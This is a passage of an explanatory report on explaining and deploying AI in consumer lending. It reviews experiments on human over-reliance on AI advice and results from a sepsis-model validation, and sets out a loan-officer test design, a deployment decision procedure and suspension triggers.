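Explaining the algorithm's logic helped people slightly when the data was wrong, but it made them worse at challenging bad logic, even as their confidence rose. The researchers suggest that people checked whether the algorithm had followed its rule and stopped asking whether the rule was sensible. A loan officer could accept a refusal based on an outdated limit for the same reason. However, in the last two cases, a refusal counted as "wrong" if it disagreed with the researchers' own prediction of missed payments, and a real lender might defend some of those refusals.

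Explaining a system through a chat assistant does not stop people from over-relying on it. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) compared a chat assistant with a dashboard of explanations. People who used the chat understood the system better and trusted it more, but both groups clearly over-relied on its advice. A version of the chat that used language model agents made the over-reliance worse. A lender should be wary of adding a chatbot to the officer's screen just because officers enjoy using it.

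### Explanations that people can check

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they gain from getting it right. To test this, they asked participants to choose the correct exit from a maze out of four options, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Half the participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze.

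The highlighting made no clear difference to over-reliance in small and medium mazes, but reduced it in the largest, where finding the route unaided took real effort. Written directions such as "left, up, right" did not, because people still had to trace them through the maze. Raising the reward from 1 cent to 50 cents per maze also reduced over-reliance. When the researchers turned the route blue after it crossed a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, although only 15 people saw that version.

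Every wrong answer in these experiments came with a highlighted route that passed through a wall, so people who looked carefully could always see the mistake. Feature attributions rarely make mistakes this visible. For example, a deduction of 75 points for a late payment looks the same whether or not the applicant paid late. The highlighted route is more like a link from the extracted income to the line on the payslip, which an officer can check in seconds.

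Another approach is to make people think before they see the advice. In the ingredients experiment, 199 people tried to find and replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in a meal, and the simulated AI was right 75% of the time. Some saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to ask for them, make their own choice first or wait 30 seconds. When the AI was wrong, people who had to ask, choose first or wait followed its choice of ingredient 48% of the time, compared with 64% for those who saw the suggestion and explanation immediately.

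That is a substantial improvement, but people with no AI did even better on the same meals, finding the right ingredient 49% of the time, compared with 27% for those who had to ask, choose or wait. The benefit of these steps was also clearer among people who said they enjoyed demanding thinking. A lender could try this on doubtful payslips by having the officer type in the income before seeing the software's figure.

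For explanations to help, people may also need to find out when they were wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed 74 studies of people working with AI. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever was better alone. When people got explanations but no feedback on the right answers, the pair did worse by 0.31 standard deviations. When they got both, the pair did better by 0.3, but the plausible range ran from −0.18 to 0.48. Only ten of the studies gave any feedback, and none directly compared giving feedback with giving none. Feedback also doesn't guarantee that explanations will help, since Bansal and colleagues gave it immediately and still found no benefit from them.

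Feedback on repayment is slow and covers only approved loans, but feedback on misread payslips can be much faster. The lender could recheck a sample of files every week and show each officer the errors they missed.

### Warnings and stated uncertainty

The best evidence that it helps to show people a system's limits comes from the fourth apartment experiment, with 800 people. Whenever an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, half of them saw a red message telling them to take this into account. They departed further from the model's inflated prices than the other half did. With the message, people who saw the model's formula also no longer did worse than those who didn't, which supports the researchers' view that the extra detail had distracted people.

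Like a good seam card, the message identified a specific oddity and appeared only where it applied. But the researchers had chosen apartments they knew the model would overprice, so every warning was justified. A card about start dates would also appear on many files with nothing wrong, so officers might learn to ignore it.

Results conflict on whether it helps to tell people how uncertain an AI is. In the ingredients experiment, telling people how confident the AI was when it was unsure made no significant difference. Raees and Papangelis also list uncertainty displays among the measures with no effect. But in *Engaging with AI* (2025), showing confidence levels made people follow correct suggestions more and wrong ones less. Having the AI ask them questions did the same. That study compared each group's decisions before and after the change, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

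In the beer review experiment, the AI's confidence figures were adjusted to match how often it was right, which makes them similar to an error rate for comparable cases. But everyone who had the AI's help saw these figures, so the experiment cannot show how much they contributed. None of these experiments tested a plain statement such as "the reader misreads 9% of phone photographs".

Arguments against the AI's answer can make people more sceptical. When Bansal and colleagues highlighted words for and against answers the AI was unsure about, people agreed with it less often, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) had better results by adapting explanations to users' reported trust. Giving counterarguments when trust was high reduced over-reliance, and giving supporting explanations when trust was low reduced under-reliance. Reported trust may therefore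 help decide when to intervene, even though it is a poor measure of whether explanations help.

General disclaimers have less support. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) suggests reducing overreliance with disclaimers, extra clicks and opening statements about a model's limits. In the British credit experiment, everyone read a warning that the algorithm could make errors, yet at least 49% of each group failed to object that a fact had been ignored. The warning may have helped a little, but it was not enough.

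Berger and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which explaining an AI's weaknesses improved people's performance on a control task. No published controlled experiment appears to have tested whether seam cards improve decisions in lending or similar work. The PatchLens test measured what people learned about language models.

### Do these results apply to loan officers?

People paid a few dollars to judge beer reviews or solve mazes may behave very differently from loan officers, who know about lending, answer for their decisions and have a queue of applications to clear. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 studies used people without relevant expertise, and seven used a simulated AI.

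It is hard to predict how professionals would differ. The review lists domain knowledge among the factors that made reliance less appropriate, citing one study, although expertise should help officers spot an implausible figure. Officers also have more at stake, which reduced over-reliance in the maze experiments, but they have less time, which makes checking harder. The lender can therefore take good ideas to test from the laboratory studies, but it cannot use them to predict how large the effects will be on its own staff.

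### A test for the lender

The lender can take real past applications, remove the names and have two experienced reviewers agree on the correct facts and decision for each. It then plants errors by changing the extracted figures but not the documents. Each officer reviews 40 files and gets the usual four minutes for each.

The software's recommendation is correct in 28 files and wrong in the other 12. Eight of those 12 have a fault that a seam card describes, such as a takeover date or a second payslip in the same file. The other four have faults that no card mentions, including overstated incomes that lead to wrong approvals. Cards should also appear on eight of the correct files, or officers will learn that a card always means an error.

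The lender randomly assigns officers to three groups, all of which can open the documents. The first group sees only the score and recommendation, the second also sees attributions, and the third sees attributions and seam cards as well.

Suppose the lender wants to detect a fall in over-reliance from 50% to 30%. The number of decisions it needs on wrong recommendations in each group is:

(2.24 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7) ÷ (0.5 − 0.3)² ≈ 109

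The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The 2.24 keeps the overall risk of a false positive at 5% across two comparisons: attributions with the score alone, and cards with attributions alone. The FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) used the same 80% and 5% for three comparisons.

One officer's decisions tend to be similar, so 12 decisions from one person provide less information than 12 from different people. If the correlation between them is 0.1, the lender needs 1 + 11 × 0.1 = 2.1 times as many decisions, or about 229 per group, and twenty officers per group would provide 240. A small lender will not have 60 officers. With ten per group, it could reliably detect only a much larger fall, from 50% to about 23%, but it could run the test jointly with the vendor's other customers.

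The results might look like this:

| Group | Wrong recommendations accepted | Over-reliance | Correct recommendations rejected | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 132 of 240 | 55% | 34 of 560 | 6% |
| Attributions | 144 of 240 | 60% | 28 of 560 | 5% |
| Attributions and seam cards | 84 of 240 | 35% | 34 of 560 | 6% |

The cards reduced over-reliance by 25 points compared with attributions alone, a difference too large to explain by chance. The five-point difference between the first two groups could easily be due to chance.

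The lender also has to allow for errors being much rarer in real work than in the test. If 5% of its 4,000 refusals a year are wrong, 200 are wrong and 3,800 are correct. One percentage point of over-reliance then affects two applicants, while one point of under-reliance affects 38. Compared with attributions alone, the cards would prevent 50 wrong refusals and lead officers to overturn 38 more correct ones. If under-reliance had risen to 9%, officers would overturn 152 more correct refusals, and the cards could do more harm than good.

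The test is too small to settle this, because its margin of error for differences in under-reliance is about five points. The lender should therefore count how often officers overturn correct refusals during the first months of real use.

It should decide before the test what result would justify each screen:

| Result | What officers should see |
|---|---|
| Neither addition clearly reduces over-reliance | The score and documents, with attributions one click away for writing letters |
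| Attributions clearly reduce over-reliance by at least 10 points, and under-reliance does not clearly rise | Attributions |
| Cards clearly reduce it by at least 10 points more, under-reliance does not clearly rise, and officers miss no more of the four unlisted faults | Seam cards as well |

In the example, the cards helped but the attributions did not. The lender might want to show the cards alone, but no group saw that version, so the lender would need to run a short follow-up test.

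Refusal letters need a separate test with members of the public. Each person could read two letters, one that states the applicant's income wrongly and one that states it correctly, along with the payslips for each. They would then say whether they would challenge each decision and what evidence they would send. The lender would need about 150 people for each version of the letter to detect a rise from 60% to 75% in the share who find the error.

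Officers who know they are taking a test will probably be more careful than usual. So after choosing a screen, the lender can add a few test files to the normal queue each week, after telling staff that it does this and making sure those files can't produce real letters or loans. Officers then work under the usual time pressure, and the lender can see whether they still read the cards after six months.

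## Deciding whether the system may be deployed

The lender can now explain many of its refusals, but it still does not know why its document reader makes mistakes with the label "Total pmts". Should an organisation refuse to use a model it cannot explain?

An organisation should refuse to deploy the system if it cannot give people the true reasons the law entitles them to, or if mistakes could do serious harm and it has not tested how often the model makes them. Otherwise, not knowing how a model works is a reason for more testing and tighter limits, but not necessarily for a ban. Some people would require an explanation before any high-stakes use, others would accept good tests and safeguards instead, and others think an organisation only has to justify its decision, however the model works.

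### Requiring an explanation first

Rudin would ban black boxes from high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. The United Arab Emirates' central bank goes further. According to the BIS, it tells firms to treat a purchased model as unfit for purpose if they do not fully understand it. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors is more flexible and suggests that insurers could use only simple models, or use complex ones only to challenge and refine traditional ones.

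The best argument for such rules is that reading a model can reveal a fault that improves its score on accuracy tests. In a well-known medical example, a neural network ranked pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. Past patients with asthma did die less often, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the ranking to decide who could do without intensive care would have endangered these patients, and testing the network against past deaths would not have revealed the problem.

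A rule that requires full understanding would exclude almost every language model, including one that only copies figures that staff can check in seconds. It could also allow a model that people understand but that predicts badly.

### What a proof of impossibility rules out

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove that four conditions cannot all hold at once:

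- The AI works in a complex environment, where even the shortest program that turns inputs into the right outputs is long.
- The AI performs well, which means it gives the right outputs a high probability.
- People can interpret the explanation.
- The explanation is completely faithful, so that someone could use it to calculate the probability of every possible output as precisely as they liked.

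The proof uses this inequality:

−log Q(y|x) + L|e| + 2 log(L|e| + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c

Q(y|x) is the probability that the AI gives output y for input x, so the first term is small when the AI performs well. The explanation e has |e| characters, each of which takes up to L bits. C(y|x) is the Kolmogorov complexity of y given x, which is the length of the shortest program that produces y from x, and c is the same constant for every AI.

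The idea resembles file compression. A complete explanation and a short code that picks out one output together form a program for producing that output, so their combined length cannot be less than that of the shortest such program. Suppose the shortest program takes 10,000 bits and the AI's first term is 2,000 bits. If we ignore the small terms, the explanation needs at least 8,000 bits, or about 1,140 characters at seven bits each.

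Suzuki and Wang assume only that nobody can interpret an explanation that is too long to read, and they don't try to define interpretability. For example, an open-weight model's weights and code are a completely faithful explanation of it, but even a small model with 7 billion parameters takes up 28 billion bits at four bits per parameter. Someone reading day and night would get through about 4 billion bits a year.

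The result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It covers only completely faithful explanations, and the researchers leave the limits on partly faithful ones to future work. Nobody can calculate in practice how complex a real environment is, so the researchers can only hypothesise that tasks such as writing text are complex enough for the limit to matter.

The explanation length that the inequality can require is also limited. A program can always print the output, so C(y|x) is never much larger than the output. "Refuse" and "1,900" take only a few bits, so the theorem puts almost no restriction on explaining a credit decision or an income figure. A short, faithful explanation of the lender's present score may still not exist, but a vendor could not cite this theorem to prove that.

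The theorem leaves three options: working on a simpler task, accepting a simpler model that performs less well, or explaining only the behaviour that matters for the purpose. Suzuki and Wang recommend partial explanations for most large models. The applicant needs to know which facts lowered her score and whether those facts are correct, and she can learn that without being able to reproduce everything the model might do.

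### Accepting tests and safeguards instead

Medicine often relies on treatments that nobody can fully explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before they knew how it worked, and they still do not know exactly why lithium stabilises mood. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) recounts how the philosopher Alex John London uses these examples to argue that patients care more about whether something works than about how. He says that always preferring a simpler but less accurate model, without evidence of some other benefit to patients, is "simply a lethal prejudice".

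Hatherley and colleagues reply that an accurate prediction helps a patient only if a doctor interprets it correctly and acts on it. Doctors may ignore a system they do not understand, so a less accurate system that is easier to understand could do more good. This argument is plausible, but the apartment-price experiments give some reason to doubt it, because people who saw the model's formula were worse at correcting its biggest mistakes.

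The comparison with drugs is also weaker for lending. A clinical trial can measure whether a treatment helps patients, but a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. A vendor can also replace a model without notice, whereas aspirin does not suddenly change.

The lender can partly fill this last gap by lending to a few of the applicants below its cut-off, chosen at random. Suppose the cut-off is 600, and 600 applicants a year score between 580 and 599. The lender approves one in ten, after checking that they can afford the repayments, and has made 120 loans after two years. If 18 of those borrowers default, the default rate is 15%, and the true rate is probably between 10% and 22%. If each default costs 3,000, the experiment costs 54,000. If only 4% of borrowers who score just above 600 default, the lender has good evidence for its cut-off.

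The BIS would let financial firms use some models that fall short of normal standards of explanation, but only if the shortfall is limited and the model is "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones. Firms might have to show this by comparing the models on very different inputs. They would also need safeguards, such as:

- frequent tests of whether results stay stable, some of them by outsiders
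- continuous monitoring, better control of data and human oversight
- "circuit breakers" that automatically stop the model in extreme conditions
- for uses that could do serious harm, the ability to stop using the model quickly if a fault appears.

The BIS does not say how large a shortfall is acceptable or how much better the model must be, but the lender's present score would probably fail the test. Readable models predict about as well as the usual black boxes on this kind of data, so the vendor would have to show a clear advantage on the lender's own loans. The document reader is easier to justify because no scorecard can read a payslip. But the BIS warns that firms may have to limit language models to low-risk uses because they do not know how developers trained the models.

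### What testing found in a hospital model

Epic Systems, which sells health-record software to hospitals, released a model in 2018 to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model gave each patient a new risk score every 15 minutes, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The model was a form of logistic regression, which people can interpret if they have its weights.

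In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on the records of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Its AUC was 0.63, meaning that it ranked a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, and the model missed 1,709 of those cases (67%), even though it raised alerts in 6,971 stays. About 12% of the stays with alerts involved sepsis. The model did flag 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not given antibiotics in time.

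Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the difference to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to official ones and left out scores from after a clinician had intervened.

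Epic disputed the findings. According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said the researchers had chosen a low alert threshold, suitable for a team that wants to check many patients, and had not tuned the model as a hospital should. It added that customers had "complete transparency" into the model, and that the model would probably have caught 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed. The threshold argument is only partly convincing, because a higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed even more cases, and the AUC does not depend on the threshold.

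A hospital could have found one problem with Epic's sepsis model by reading its list of inputs, although reading the weights would not have shown that the model would miss two-thirds of the hospital's sepsis cases. One of the inputs was antibiotics, and a doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) think this may have contributed to the model's poor performance. Epic's own tests could easily have missed the problem, because they counted sepsis from the moment a clinician acted.

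Epic released a second version in 2022. The 2026 study compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of model | Regression with fixed weights | Many decision trees, adjusted to each health system |
| AUC | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis, with the threshold set to catch 60% of cases | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

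The version harder to read did better at every site. But the score needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 at one health system and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients or raise far too many alarms. The study did not measure whether the alerts saved lives. In August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version.

The lender should therefore test any score on its own customers, even a score it can read. It should also read the list of inputs before it trusts a good test result.

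### Justifying the decision instead of the model

Górski compares a bank that uses a credit score to a judge who hears an expert witness. Nobody expects the judge to describe the neurons that fired while she reached her verdict, but she has to give her own reasons and cannot just say that the expert decided the case. A bank should likewise set out the facts, the relevant law and contract terms, and an argument that connects them, so that the applicant and any supervisor can examine its reasoning.

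This is a good standard for the lender's own conduct, and the random loans make it easier to meet. A letter to someone whose 580 is correct could include this paragraph:

> We set our pass mark at 600 because about 15 in every 100 borrowers who scored between 580 and 599 did not repay. Among those who scored just above 600, it was about 4 in 100.

But a persuasive justification can still be wrong. The lender could have cited responsible lending rules to the applicant with the misread payslip, even though she earns 2,400. Górski suggests that language models might one day draft justifications, guided by a layer of logical rules, but accepts that they can invent facts. A lender that used these drafts without checking the facts could give convincing justifications for any of its mistakes.

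The lender therefore still has to find out which facts lowered the score and check that they are true, even if it never learns how the model works in every other case.

### Why a human reviewer may add little

The BIS lists human oversight among the measures that can compensate for a poor explanation. But a reviewer who sees only what the model shows has no way to catch its mistakes. Suppose 200 of the lender's 4,000 refusals a year are wrong, and nothing on the officer's screen distinguishes them from the rest. If she overturned 200 refusals, she would correct about ten mistakes and reverse about 190 sound decisions. If she approved every recommendation, all 200 mistakes would remain and the lender would still have to pay for the review.

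Górski describes how automated risk assessments contributed to discrimination against families in the Dutch childcare benefits system. Officials followed the results because the "computer said so" and they had nothing else to go on.

A nurse who receives a sepsis alert can check it by examining the patient. To check a loan recommendation, an officer needs the payslip, the bank statements, the applicant's own account and enough time to compare them. Even then, experiments on over-reliance suggest that some officers will accept wrong recommendations they could have caught. If the lender cannot give its reviewers independent evidence, it should not count their review as a safeguard.

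### A procedure for deciding

The lender can decide about each use of a model separately, by asking four questions.

1. **Legal duty.** Can it give everyone affected the true reasons that the law requires? If not, it should not deploy the system for that decision, however accurate it is.
2. **Severity.** What could a wrong output do to someone?
3. **Reversibility.** Would the lender find the mistake and be able to put it right in time?
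4. **Evidence.** How well has the system performed on the lender's own cases, compared with the simplest alternative?

If the system passes the legal question, the other three answers lead to one of four outcomes:

| Harm from a mistake | Good results on its own cases | Mixed results | No tests of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Deploy | Deploy with limits | Deploy with limits |
| Serious, but the lender can find and undo it | Deploy if staff can check each output; otherwise deploy with limits | Use only as advice | Do not deploy |
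| Serious and permanent | Deploy with limits | Use only as advice | Do not deploy |

Limits could include a small trial, a fixed end date or a restriction to the kinds of case the lender has tested. The BIS similarly suggests that regulators could allow models that calculate how much capital a bank must hold only for certain risks. "Use only as advice" means that someone with independent evidence makes the decision. The label alone is not enough, because under the SCHUFA ruling a score can still be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. If the lender does not deploy the system, it can still run it in the background while staff compare its outputs with what happens.

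The lender's systems would get different answers:

- **The readable scorecard: deploy.** A wrongful refusal is serious, but the lender can reverse it if it finds the error soon enough. Staff can recalculate every score, and the scorecard has done well on past loans.
- **The present score: deploy with limits.** It has also done well on past loans, but nobody at the lender can recalculate it. The lender should use it only until the scorecard is ready, and only if the vendor's reasons pass its checks.
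- **The document reader: deploy with limits.** Staff can check its figures, but it misreads most payslips with the label "Total pmts", so those should go to a person.
- **A language model that flags letters about illness or lost work: use only as advice.** If it finds only eight in ten of these letters, staff can read the ones it flags but should not assume that the other files contain none.
- **A language model that reads the whole application and decides: do not deploy.** The lender could not show that the reasons it gave were the ones that produced the decision.

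### The lender's file and its reply

The lender should be able to show a court or regulator how it decided to use the system and how it treated this applicant.

| Part of the file | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Choice of models | Comparison of the present score with a readable model on the same past loans; results for the document reader on 500 test documents |
| Evidence from use | Defaults by score, including the random loans; results of the test with loan officers |
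| Known problems | Takeover dates, files with two payslips and longer loans, each with a person responsible and a repair date |
| Contracts | The vendor's definition of default, and the terms on versions, logs and help with complaints |
| Approval | The outcome for each system, its limits, who approved it, the next review date and the events that would suspend it |
| Her application | The payslip, the reading of 1,900 and its place on the page, both model versions and the score of 580 |
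| The investigation | All 100 test runs on her payslip, the corrected score of 605 and the lender's reply |

Its full reply to her could read:

> You asked why we refused your loan. We made a mistake, and we have withdrawn the refusal. We use two computer programs. The first, which reads your documents, recorded your monthly income as 1,900, which is your basic pay, and left out your shift allowance of 500. The second calculates a score from your income and other facts about your finances. We refuse applications that score below 600. You scored 580, mainly because 1,900 is low compared with your regular outgoings of 1,100. Your payslip shows an income of 2,400. We recalculated your score with that figure and it came to 605, which is a pass. We enclose a list of all the facts we used and where each one came from. If any of them is wrong, or you want to discuss the decision, you can call Maria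 Lund, who can look at your application again and has the authority to change the result.

The lender also needs to search its past refusals for the same problem. Suppose it finds 46 refused applicants whose payslips carry the label, and 17 of them pass once staff correct their incomes. It should write to all 17 without waiting for complaints, since many will not have noticed the mistake.

### When to suspend the system

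The lender should decide in advance what would make it stop using the system, because a manager with a backlog of applications will be tempted to explain a problem away. It should also listen to its staff. The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, a few weeks after its first COVID-19 patient arrived, because nurses reported getting too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* suggests that the change in patients may have made the model less accurate, but adds that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when a hospital is short of resources.

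| Event | What the lender stops |
|---|---|
| The vendor changes the scoring model without notice, or a fixed test application gets a different score | All refusals based on the score |
| The vendor's reasons are missing or fail the lender's checks | All refusals based on the score |
| Staff find at least ten misread incomes in a monthly sample of 200 | Automatic reading of payslips |
| One label or layout causes repeated errors | Automatic reading of those payslips |
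| New borrowers default at twice the expected rate | Automatic approvals |
| Several officers independently report the same fault | The affected cases, until someone has investigated |

The threshold of ten assumes that the reader normally gets 2% of incomes wrong, or about four in 200. Chance would then produce ten or more errors in a monthly sample only about once every eleven years. If the error rate rose to 6%, a single sample would reveal it about three times in four.

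The lender can suspend the reader only if it has another way to process applications. With 10,000 applications a year, staff would have to read the documents for about 190 a week, which would take about 16 hours at five minutes each. The lender should train staff to do this before launch and have them practise at least once a year. Someone other than the manager who bought the system should decide when to switch the reader back on, after checking that the repair works on the cases that failed.
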